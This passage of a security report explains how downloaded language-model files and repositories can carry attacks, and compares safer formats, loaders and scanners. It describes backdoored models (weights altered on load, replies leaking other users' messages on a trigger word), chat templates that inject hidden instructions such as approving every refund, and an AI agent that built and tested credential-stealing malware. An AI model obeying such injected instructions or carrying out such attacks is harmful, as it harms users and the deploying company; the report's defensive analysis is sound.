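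The attacker's code might also get around the refund limit, even though the application now enforces it in code. Python code can replace functions in a running program. *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* gives the example of replacing a password check with one that sends each password to the attacker's server. It would be just as easy to replace the function that enforces the 100-euro limit, and an attacker who had the payment credentials could bypass that function altogether.

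It would be safer to run the model in a separate program under an account with few rights, and to let another service hold the payment credentials and enforce the refund limits. The attacker could still read the prompts, which contain names and orders, and could make the model request any refund, but the other service would reject requests over the limits.

### Two malicious models on Hugging Face

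In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and then runs the attacker's commands. Because the victim's computer opens the connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it. Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face uses to check pickle files, had not flagged either model. ReversingLabs, which sells a tool that does detect them, named the technique nullifAI.

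PyTorch models are normally ZIP archives, but whoever made these two compressed them with 7z instead. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan missed them. The format also made the models less dangerous, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them and a victim would presumably have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a finished attack, and it mentions no victims.

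The pickles inside the archives were also damaged. The reverse shell came at the beginning, and the instructions broke off in an error shortly after it. To test the effect of such damage, ReversingLabs made two harmless pickles that write a short text file to disk, one intact and one made invalid by a single extra byte near the end. Picklescan warned about the intact file, but on the damaged one it stopped with an error and reported no dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when it loaded the damaged file, but only after writing the text file to disk.

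Zanki, a ReversingLabs researcher, told CyberScoop in *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* that Picklescan first checked whether a file was valid and only then looked for dangerous functions. Python's loader, however, runs each instruction as soon as it reads it, without checking the file first, so an error later in the file does not undo the instructions that have already run. The format works this way so that a program can start rebuilding an object while the rest of the file is still arriving over the network.

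ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan so that it identifies threats in damaged files, but Python still runs a damaged pickle up to the point where it breaks. If a downloaded model fails to load, malicious code in it may already have run, so the kettle company's engineer should not simply try the next one.

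### Changing the model while it loads

Attackers who plant code in a model file usually don't know where it will run. The server may have no internet access, or the program may have too few permissions for the code to steal much. Trail of Bits' 2024 post *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* showed that the code can get around these limits by altering the model itself, a technique the firm named Sleepy Pickle.

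Once the model is in memory, the code can overwrite some of its weights or replace the functions that handle its inputs and outputs. Trail of Bits tried overwriting weights in GPT-2-XL, an early language model. The researchers used a model-editing method to calculate a small change that would make the model repeat a false and dangerous medical claim while leaving its other knowledge intact. They then added code to the pickle that applied this change on loading, which made the file less than 0.1% larger. The code also checked the computer's time zone before acting, so a model could behave well when tested in one country and badly when used in another.

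For the support assistant, the second way is probably worse. In another demonstration, Trail of Bits replaced the function that produces the model's answers with one that also recorded what users typed. When a message contained a secret word, the reply included everything recorded so far. An attacker posing as a customer could use this to collect messages from the kettle company's other customers. A firewall would not help, because the stolen messages would leave through the chat window like any other reply.

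The attack alters the model's weights only in memory, so comparing the stored weights with the publisher's originals would show no difference. Trail of Bits says the attack leaves no trace on disk, but this is true only of the altered weights. The instructions that alter them still have to be in a pickle file, and someone who inspects that file may find them. It need not be the model's own file, because any pickle that the same program loads could change the model.

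These were demonstrations, and the post gives no figures for how reliably they worked. Kellas and colleagues' list of payloads from real malicious models does not include this one. It may be rare because an attacker who can run code often has simpler ways to profit, though an altered model would also be harder to notice than a reverse shell.

### Other formats that can carry executable parts

Pickle accounts for almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face, according to Kellas and colleagues, but other formats have similar weaknesses. TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's computations along with its weights, can contain parts that run during loading. HDF5 files, which the neural-network library Keras has long used for saved models, can too. TensorFlow's SavedModel format allows operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, although Kellas and colleagues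 knew of no real attack that had done so. Safetensors stores only numbers and a description of their layout, so its files contain no instructions for a loader to run.

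## Choosing a file format and a safe way to load it

The kettle company can avoid these attacks by using a file format that cannot call functions. If the model it wants is available only as a pickle, a restricted loader can block the calls an attacker would normally use, although such loaders have had security flaws too.

### Inside a safetensors file

Safetensors stores tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. In Hugging Face's specification, a file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. The header follows in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the rest of the file is a single block of numbers.

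Suppose a tiny model has just one tensor, named `w`, with two rows and two columns. The header could be:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

Here `F32` means 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take up 4 bytes each. The two offsets are the start and end of the tensor within the block of numbers. The header is 57 bytes long, so the whole file has 81 bytes:

| Bytes | Content | What the loader learns |
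|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | The number 57 | How long the header is |
| 9–65 | The header | The name, number type, shape and position of each tensor |
| 66–81 | Four numbers of 4 bytes each | The weights |

The loader reads the header length, 57, and then the 57 bytes of the header. It calculates that 2 × 2 numbers of 4 bytes need 16 bytes, checks this against the offsets, and copies those 16 bytes into an array. A real model's header has one such entry per tensor. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a short script that fetches only the length and the header of GPT-2 from the hub, so an engineer can list a model's tensors before downloading any weights.

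None of these steps calls a function named in the file. The header has fields for a tensor's name, type, shape and position, but not for a function. If an attacker named a tensor `os.system`, the loader would treat that name only as a label.

The attacker could still look for a bug in the loader, for example by declaring a tensor larger than the file. The source code of version 0.7.0 on docs.rs therefore defines separate errors for a header over 100 megabytes, invalid offsets, and data whose size does not match the declared shape and type.

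Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and cite independent audits. One of these, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), reported as its main finding that the library did not properly compare the header with the size of the data, so an attacker could append anything to a valid file and it would remain valid. For example, someone could add a ZIP archive containing a second model after byte 81 of the file above. A program that reads safetensors would load `w`, while one that reads ZIP archives would load the other model, so a company might test one model and run another. The format's rules now require the tensors to fill the data block exactly, and the loader rejects a file with anything left over.

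The main drawback of safetensors is that it cannot store a model's structure. The program that loads the file must already have the code for the model's layers, which it fills with the stored weights. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, says that safetensors "gives the most safety" but supports the least. This hardly matters for a language model with a common design, because the usual libraries already contain the code. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to publish its code separately.

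### Four formats compared

Two other formats matter for the support assistant. GGUF, which appeared in August 2023, suits programs that run language models locally. ONNX makes it easier to move a model between frameworks.

| Format | What it can store | What can execute |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object, including weights, structure and training settings | Any function available on the computer, during loading |
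| Safetensors | Tensors and short text notes | Nothing in the file |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and a chat template | No known dangerous operation during loading, but the application later runs the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into a prompt |
| ONNX | Weights and structure, as a graph of mathematical operations | The operations in the graph, some of which an attacker could abuse in particular settings |

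Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that used ONNX operations in this way. The last column covers only what each format permits, but a programming error in the software that reads a file could let an attacker in through any of the four formats.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats on Hugging Face ten times over about two years. In the last count, in March 2025, 45% of popular repositories had a pickle model. The number of repositories popular enough to count grew from 2,296 to 16,661 over that period.

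Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors had another 1.7 billion, but many of those users may have downloaded only the safetensors version. The 400 million figure is therefore a better guide to how often people had no safer file to choose. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickles.

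These figures are now a year and a half old. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) still calls pickle the most popular format, but it cites Kellas and colleagues for this and has no new count. The share may have risen or fallen since. Downloads of pickle models were still rising in March 2025, but safetensors has gained support since then. In April 2026 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

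Pickle persists partly because it is still PyTorch's default format for both saving and loading, according to *Serialization semantics* in the version 2.9 documentation. Publishers also tend to leave the old pickle file in place when they add a safetensors version, so that existing programs keep working.

Large language models are in a better position than the overall figures suggest. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released as safetensors. However, Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three that included an extra pickle file of training settings. The support assistant doesn't need those settings to answer customers, so the engineer can skip downloading that file.

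### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch has a restricted loader for models that exist only as pickles. PyTorch added it in version 1.13 in November 2022, but users had to turn it on themselves until it became the default in version 2.6. PyTorch's announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, called the old default "inherently unsafe" and cited a recent attack by an intern at ByteDance.

The weights-only loader follows the same kind of instructions as Python's pickle machine but limits the dangerous ones. When it reaches GLOBAL, it looks up the requested name in a fixed table instead of importing it, and refuses any name that is missing, according to comments in PyTorch's source code. The table contains PyTorch's types for tensors and numbers, the functions that rebuild them, and a few simple containers. BUILD, which can call a method on an object, works on only three types. The handwritten pickle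 that printed "hello world" would fail at its first instruction, because `os.system` is not in the table.

The loader's protection works best when the file contains only a state dict, a table that matches names to tensors. PyTorch recommends saving models in this form. An older file may instead contain the complete model as a Python object, with classes that the loader does not recognise. PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the protection off for such files, which is reasonable for a researcher's own old files but dangerous for files from a stranger.

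Kellas and colleagues checked how often the loader refuses real models, using the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories in their survey. They could analyse 1,426, and 219 of those (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader would refuse. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 functions and classes caused all the refusals, and many came from widely used libraries such as NumPy, so a refusal is weak evidence that a model is malicious.

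A user can add a missing function to the table but has to decide whether it is safe. Few users can judge this well, and some libraries give them no choice. The library mentioned earlier that turns the protection off is flair, which is used for analysing text. Hugging Face's scanner flagged the imports of one flair model, which has over a million downloads, as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to go through the model's operations and then read flair's source code to establish that it was harmless.

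A library can also maintain a list of allowed classes for its users. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes how Megatron Core, a library for training large models, registers its own classes with PyTorch's loader. For one kind of data in its saved models, Megatron Core uses a narrower loader that accepts only basic Python types and the parts needed to rebuild a tensor.

### Flaws in the weights-only loader

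Researchers have found two serious flaws in the loader since 2025. The first, listed as *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, let a malicious model run commands even with the protection on. It affects PyTorch up to version 2.5.1 and has a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The related advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery and notes that people had turned the loader on for safety. A discussion on a PyTorch developer forum links the flaw to TorchScript, the older format that can contain executable parts. PyTorch's loading function could apparently pass a file to the TorchScript loader, where the allowlist did not apply.

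Version 2.6 fixed this flaw and made the weights-only loader the default. The flaw therefore mostly affected careful users of older versions, who had turned that protection on themselves and trusted it.

Zhou also found the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, published in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader let a file apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object. It also failed to check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the file. Either mistake could corrupt the program's memory and might let an attacker run code without calling any forbidden function. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and is fixed in version 2.10.

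An allowlist could not have prevented this second flaw, because the loader mishandled instructions that were permitted. The Safetensors loader also has to compare declared and actual sizes, but it has far fewer operations where a programmer could make such a mistake.

The protection also doesn't cover every way of loading a PyTorch file. In *Submit #774681* (March 2026), the contributor ez-lbz reported that the separate loader for PyTorch's `.pt2` format can fall back to ordinary pickle without a warning. OSV's database entry, *CVE-2026-4538* (2026), rates this at only 1.9, partly because the attack has to start on the victim's own computer. That score seems low for a company that downloads models, since the download puts the attacker's file on the computer.

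Pradhan and colleagues claim that ShadowPickle is the first attack to get past the weights-only loader, but the attack requires the victim's Python environment to already contain a tampered version of a module on the approved list. An attacker who can arrange that, for example through a malicious software package, may be able to run code without using the model file.

The company can deal with the two loader flaws by updating PyTorch. Version 2.14 came out on 2 September (PyTorch, 2026), after both fixes.

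### How PickleBall builds an allowlist for each library

The weights-only loader uses one default list for every model. Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, makes a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code before anyone loads a model.

PickleBall relies on the idea that a model file should contain only what the library needs to rebuild one kind of object. It starts with the class that defines the model. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for each new class it finds until there are none left.

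For example, the model class in Kellas and colleagues' simplified library, described earlier, has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall permits the class and checks its one attribute, an array of weights. The array class does have one, which returns a function for reading weights from disk, and PickleBall permits that function too. The function's only argument is a file name, which is plain text, so the analysis ends there. Nothing in the library leads to `os.system`, so loading a file that tries to call it raises an error.

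PickleBall keeps one list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of the functions it may call. For flair, it permitted 1,186 imports and 62 calls. The analysis can leave harmless imports off the first list, because Python programs can attach new kinds of data to an object while they run. So when a file imports something not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and stops only if the program later tries to use it. Several flair models load this way because the missing parts are leftover training records that the models never use.

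The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. It stopped all the malicious models and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%), with the same results as an unrestricted loader. The weights-only loader also stopped all the malicious models but loaded only 157 harmless ones (62.3%). Breaking the results down by library shows where the difference comes from:

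| Harmless models | Number | Weights-only loader | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 | 95 | 0 | 46 |
| From the other 12 libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's built-in loader comes entirely from four libraries, which handle text analysis, audio and images. On the other twelve it did slightly worse, because two speech models load a second pickle while running. YOLO image models caused 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mostly because their files refer to the same classes under inconsistent names. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer PickleBall for a language model.

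The perfect score on malicious models also calls for some caution. Of the 84 models, 82 came from Hugging Face, where existing scanners had found them, and the researchers made the other two. All 84 called functions that a model doesn't need. An attacker who knew about PickleBall would try to build an attack from permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but acknowledge that their tool does not rule one out. The attacker would have some extra functions to choose from, since PickleBall permitted at least 61 calls for each library, while the models themselves used between two and eleven.

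PickleBall made loading only about 2.6% slower on average, though the comparison was with the Python version of pickle, not the faster C version. Creating a list took a median of 14 seconds, and a library needs a new one only when its code changes. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it, so the kettle company couldn't yet install the tool and rely on it without further work.

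### An order of preference for the support assistant

The company should take the first of these options that is available:

1. Download the model as safetensors and leave any pickle files in the repository behind.
2. Use a GGUF version if the program that runs the model requires one, and check the chat template first.
3. If there is only a pickle, convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine, using the weights-only loader in a current version of PyTorch.
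4. If the weights-only loader refuses the pickle, choose a different model.

Most companies in this position will never need to go past the second step, because there are so many language models to choose from. The document search needs a separate model to calculate embeddings, and the engineer should choose that model's file in the same way. An older embedding model may well be available only as a pickle. In Kellas and colleagues' test, the weights-only loader accepted all 76 models from sentence_transformers, a popular embedding library.

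Most refused models are probably harmless, but the alternatives to the fourth step are to judge unfamiliar functions one by one or to turn the protection off. A support assistant rarely depends on one particular model, but a company that does need a refused one could read the library's source code, add the missing functions, and load the file only on the isolated machine.

That machine can be a temporary virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or company data. The engineer copies the pickle in, loads it, saves the tensors as safetensors, copies out only the new file and deletes the machine. If malicious code gets past the weights-only loader, there is nothing on the machine to steal and no network to send data over. The code could still write a false output file, such as a pickle renamed to end in `.safetensors`, so the engineer should open the result only with the safetensors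 library, which would reject a renamed pickle.

A conversion machine with access to other systems is an attractive target. The security firm HiddenLayer found that an attacker could use a malicious model to take over Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could then have proposed changes to any repository on the site while posing as the conversion bot. The company should therefore keep its own Hugging Face access token off the conversion machine.

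Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes its instructions but saves the weights as they are in memory. If malicious code runs during loading, it can alter the weights before the engineer saves them, as in Trail of Bits' Sleepy Pickle demonstration. The safetensors file would then contain the altered weights but none of the code that altered them. The engineer should therefore use the weights-only loader even on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

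## Checking the code, settings and templates that come with the weights

Suppose the kettle company's engineer has found a language model in safetensors format. The weights can't call any function, but they come in a repository, a folder on a model hub that usually also holds a configuration file describing the model's structure, files for splitting text into tokens, and a chat template. Some repositories also hold Python files. Any of these other files can be malicious even if the weights are harmless.

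In the simplest case, the user runs the malicious code themselves, and a safe file format does not protect them. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. It included a Python script that downloaded and ran a program for stealing data from Windows computers. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026), the repository topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though somebody may have inflated the figures to make it look trustworthy.

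### What trust_remote_code does

A library can also run a repository's Python files while it loads the model. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running language models, includes the code for common designs. Researchers who invent a new design often put its code in the same repository as the weights, and an entry in the configuration file specifies which Python file Transformers should use. That file runs with all the permissions of the program that loads the model, just as code in a malicious pickle does.

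The setting `trust_remote_code` determines whether Transformers may run code from a model's repository. It is off by default. The security vendor Penligent notes that the documentation advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. The code is called remote because it comes from the hub, but it runs on the user's own machine.

Turning the setting off blocks code from the hub only if the library checks the setting every time it is about to run downloaded code. In 2026 researchers found several cases in which the library didn't make this check. Tarre (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* that many organisations rely on the setting to limit the risk from unfamiliar models. They assume that no code from the hub can run while it is off.

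### How models got past the setting

The most serious case for a language model is CVE-2026-4372, which the security firm Pluto Security disclosed on 4 June. A model's configuration file could make Transformers download and run code from a second repository controlled by the attacker, even with `trust_remote_code` off. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* explains that the standard command for loading a language model was enough to trigger this, without the victim noticing. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because it did not involve the weights.

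Version 5.3.0 of Transformers fixed the flaw. Tarre lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as affected, while the official entry in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-4372 (GCVE-0-2026-4372)* lists all versions before 5.3.0. The same entry includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no attacks using the flaw but rated its technical impact "total".

A second Transformers flaw affected LightGlue, a model for matching images. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), the library read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the repository's configuration file, and that value overrode the user's choice. An attacker could therefore give their own code permission to run.

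On 27 July, the security firm Zafran published three more flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. The library is downloaded about seven million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

- In the first, Diffusers made the check while downloading a model, not when it was about to run the code. If a user combined a model from one repository with custom code from another, the library checked the first repository's files and ran the second's code. If the model was already on disk, there was no download and so no check. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* traces these failures to the position of the check.
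- In the second, a user who requested no custom code could still get some. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44827* explains that the library turned the empty setting into a file name and ran the file if the repository contained one with that name.
- In the third, the library checked the files and later loaded them from a folder whose contents could have changed in the meantime, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45804*.

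All three flaws let the library run code it had not checked, and version 0.38.0 fixed them. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* describes how the developers fixed the first by moving the check into the single function that loads all such code, wherever it comes from. The main Transformers flaw seems to have had a similar cause, because the setting did not control one of the ways the library fetched and ran code. The LightGlue flaw shows that a check in the right place can still fail if the attacker supplies the value it checks.

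Settings can also cause code to run even if the repository contains no Python files. In 2025 the security firm Palo Alto Networks found such flaws in NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which was developed by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three libraries passed a model's metadata to Hydra, a library that builds objects from written settings. The metadata was supposed to name the parts of the model, but Hydra would call any function named there, including one that runs commands. This could happen even with safetensors weights, because the safetensors loader does not control what another library does with the metadata.

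The support assistant generates no images, so the company can leave Diffusers off its server. The assistant may well use Transformers, which should be version 5.3.0 or later. But updating closes only the known gaps, and so many were found in one year that the company should not rely on this setting alone.

### A malicious repository that an AI agent built

One attacker needed none of these flaws. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a credential-stealing program disguised as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. The software security company JFrog discovered it, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

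The repository had three ways to run the attacker's code. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which would run if the user turned on `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of the restricted environment in which Transformers processes it. PyTorch's weights-only loader blocks the pickles, and Transformers blocks the template, but some model servers process templates without this restriction.

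The code collected the program's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, and looked for credentials to Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on servers. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company whose server regularly downloads models from Hugging Face might see nothing odd about that connection.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the repository using ARTEX. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source framework for authorised security testing, in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Criminals began using it within weeks of its release in July. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tried the model on its own machine and so published its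 API key and database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

About five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. This one had no weights, so it contained no pickle for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent itself. The campaign shows that one person could publish and revise malicious repositories within hours, though not that AI agents are good at this kind of attack.

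### How a chat template can change the prompt

The support assistant's chat template turns a conversation into a prompt. When a customer reports a broken kettle, the template writes a marker for the system prompt, the refund rules, a marker for the customer, the complaint, and then a marker for the start of the model's reply. GGUF files store the template inside the model file. Models in safetensors format usually keep it in a separate file, so teams that choose safetensors still need to check it.

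Templates are written in Jinja, a simple programming language for producing text, with conditions and loops. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) notes that popular programs written in C++ process templates without Python, so the usual tricks for running operating-system commands do not work there. But an attacker can still do plenty of harm, because a template can add any text to the prompt.

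For example, a malicious template might look for the word "refund" in the customer's message and add a system instruction to approve every request. The customer would see only a friendly reply. A guardrail that checked the message before the template ran would miss the instruction, because it would not have been added yet. The instruction would also be missing from the logs if the company recorded messages and replies but not the finished prompt. The limits in the refund service would still apply.

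Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this attack in July 2025. The security firm also showed that a repository could display a clean template on its web page while the file people downloaded contained a different one. Its later study, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, tested malicious templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. Pillar points out that anyone who reads a template can find the added conditions, but that few people treat templates as code that needs a security review.

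A template can also improve security. Pillar wrote one that removed role markers from users' messages and marked where those messages began and ended. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, it raised seven models' refusal rate for jailbreaks by an average of 12.5%, without making them worse at ordinary requests. Pillar changed the template and the system prompt together, so the template's own contribution is unclear.

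### Five malicious GGUF repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. The report, published the next day, identified five malicious GGUF repositories with 2,428 downloads in total. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. There may be others that the scan could not recognise.

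Two of the repositories came from an account called Mir2k and three from one called timdedid. All five offered "uncensored" models, which people have altered to refuse fewer requests. The two accounts used different attacks, and in both cases loading the file was not enough to infect a computer:

| Account | What the file does by itself | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | The template tells the model to begin every reply with a command. A malicious Windows program sits at the end of the file, where model software does not read it. | Someone runs the command, which extracts the program from the model file and starts it. |
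| timdedid | If the last message contains a common phrase, the template adds a false system instruction to download and run a script. | The model obeys, and the application lets it run commands. |

Mir2k's program could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The account uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced them on 26 November. Anyone who downloaded a model before then got the malicious program but not the instruction that made the model display the command. Düzgün could not obtain a copy of timdedid's script, so its purpose is unknown.

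Düzgün claims more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Even the number of people who downloaded a model would not show how many ran the command or gave an agent permission to run it. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

Reports differ on whether the models were still available, mainly because their authors checked on different days. Düzgün found all five online on 27 November. Faisal wrote on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed this through the hub's API on 29 November. Disabling a repository doesn't delete the copies people already have, and downloads had reached 2,807 by then, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. KIberblick also found that Ollama's model library still offered a copy of one timdedid file, with 173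 downloads.

Neither attack would have achieved much against the support assistant. It has no tool for running commands, so timdedid's instruction would fail. With Mir2k's template, customers would see a strange command at the top of every reply, but the command would not work on their computers because they don't have the model file. An attacker who wrote a template for customer-support programs could do more by requesting refunds or order details through the assistant's tools.

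### Checking a repository for the support assistant

The engineer should start from the publisher's official website and follow its link to the model, because a repository's name can include a well-known model that its owner had nothing to do with. Before downloading anything, the engineer should also update Transformers, PyTorch and the program that will run the model. `trust_remote_code` should stay off. The remaining checks take four steps:

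1. Choose one exact revision of the repository and download only that. Each revision has its own identifier, called a commit. The engineer should record it along with a hash of each file, a short value that changes if the file changes. A server that always fetches the latest revision would have picked up Mir2k's new template automatically.
2. List every file and find out what each is for. A language model with a common design needs no Python files, and the engineer should not download any it doesn't need.
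3. Read the configuration, the template and any code that remains. With GGUF, the engineer should read the template in the downloaded file and not rely on the one shown on the web page.
4. Load the model for the first time on a machine with no network connection, passwords or access keys.

The next table shows what the engineer should look for in the second and third steps.

| Part of the repository | What to expect | Reason to stop and investigate |
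|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safetensors or GGUF files of a plausible size | There are no weights, or only a pickle |
| Configuration | The name of a design that Transformers already supports | An entry that names a Python file or another repository |
| Scripts and Python files | None | Any that the model supposedly needs |
| Chat template | The same text as in the original publisher's version | A search for particular words in a message, a web address or a command |
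| Description | Instructions for a standard library | Instructions to run a script from the repository |

Ordinary templates can be long, and many contain English sentences, such as instructions for requesting a tool. Comparing a template with the original publisher's is therefore quicker than judging every line. If whoever converted the model to GGUF also changed the template, the change may be a harmless repair, but the engineer should be able to explain what each altered line does.

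Pinning a revision has limits. KIberblick points out that a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed, not that it is harmless. The recorded commit also covers only one repository, so if the configuration points to a second one, the code there can still change. The company should store the approved files on its own server and install the support assistant from there. If somebody later publishes a list of malicious files, the company can check their hashes against it. Checking who made the files requires signatures and other records of origin.

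Loading the model offline would have prevented attackers from exploiting the main Transformers flaw, unless the second repository's code was already on the machine. The program in JFrog's case would have had no secrets to steal and no way to send them out. But malicious code can wait before acting, as Trail of Bits showed with code that first checked the computer's time zone, so an uneventful first run is weak evidence that the model is safe. The server that runs the support assistant's model should therefore have no internet access either. It only needs to exchange prompts and replies with the application, which it can do over the company's internal network.

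If another server must download from Hugging Face, ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads to the hub at the proxy that carries the company's web traffic. The server could still download models, but the program in JFrog's case could not have sent stolen credentials through the hub.

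## Scanning model files for malicious content

Before loading a downloaded file, the kettle company's engineer can also run a model scanner, a program that checks model files for signs of malicious content. Hugging Face already runs several on the files it hosts. Most scanners focus on pickle because nearly all known malicious models use it.

### Types of scanner

A static scanner examines a file without running it. For a pickle, it usually identifies the functions and classes the file would import and checks them against a prepared list. ModelScan uses a denylist, so it flags only names its developers know to be dangerous. Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags any name not on it. PickleScan combines the two approaches.

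Trail of Bits argues that a denylist can never be complete, because its developers would have to list the dangerous imports of almost every Python library. An allowlist avoids this problem but tends to flag harmless models, which often import functions from many libraries.

A dynamic scanner loads the model in isolation and records its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. ModelTracer, the one Pradhan and colleagues tested, looks for suspicious calls, such as one that starts another program. This can expose an attack regardless of which function the file names. But the scan runs the attacker's code, so the isolation has to hold. It can also miss an attack if the code waits before acting or detects that it is on a test machine.

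A learned classifier is trained on labelled examples to tell harmless files from malicious ones. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes one that ignores the names of imported functions and uses only the share of the file that each type of pickle instruction makes up.

The scanner *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to static analysis. It follows the pickle's instructions step by step without carrying out any risky imports or calls, and discards the routine steps. The language model then classifies the remaining steps as either an attack or the normal rebuilding of a model. The scanner can therefore flag a function in one file and allow the same function in another.

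### What Hugging Face's warnings mean

Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, a general antivirus program, each time somebody changes the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The site also checks the imports in pickle files with PickleScan. Pradhan and colleagues list three more scanners on the site: JFrog's, Protect AI's Guardian, and VirusTotal, which collects results from dozens of antivirus programs. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms, because code inside a model file is not always malicious.

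If a scanner finds one file unsafe, the site shows a warning. A file with no label may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have ended in an error, so the absence of a warning does not show that the file passed.

Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels on pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of 8,859 files with a valid result, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. They inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand and found them harmless. Most were versions of the YOLO image model that use `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by its name. An attacker could misuse `getattr`, but it is needed to rebuild these models from their files.

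In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, someone from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reported that one of its models had been labelled unsafe, probably by mistake. A reply quoted Hugging Face's disclaimer that the check is "not 100% foolproof".

All 21 false alarms were for repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. An unsafe label on a week-old repository from an unknown account deserves more attention.

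In the same survey, 9.3% of the 10,023 repositories had a pickle model. Kellas and colleagues' earlier figure of 45%, for March 2025, also included older repositories, so the two are not directly comparable, but new models seem to rely on pickle much less.

### How many malicious models there are

The largest published search with a detailed method is now two years old. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, ran a scanner called MalHug for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug picks out files that use risky functions and translates their pickle instructions into Python code. It then traces how data moves through that code, for example from a computer's stored settings to a network request.

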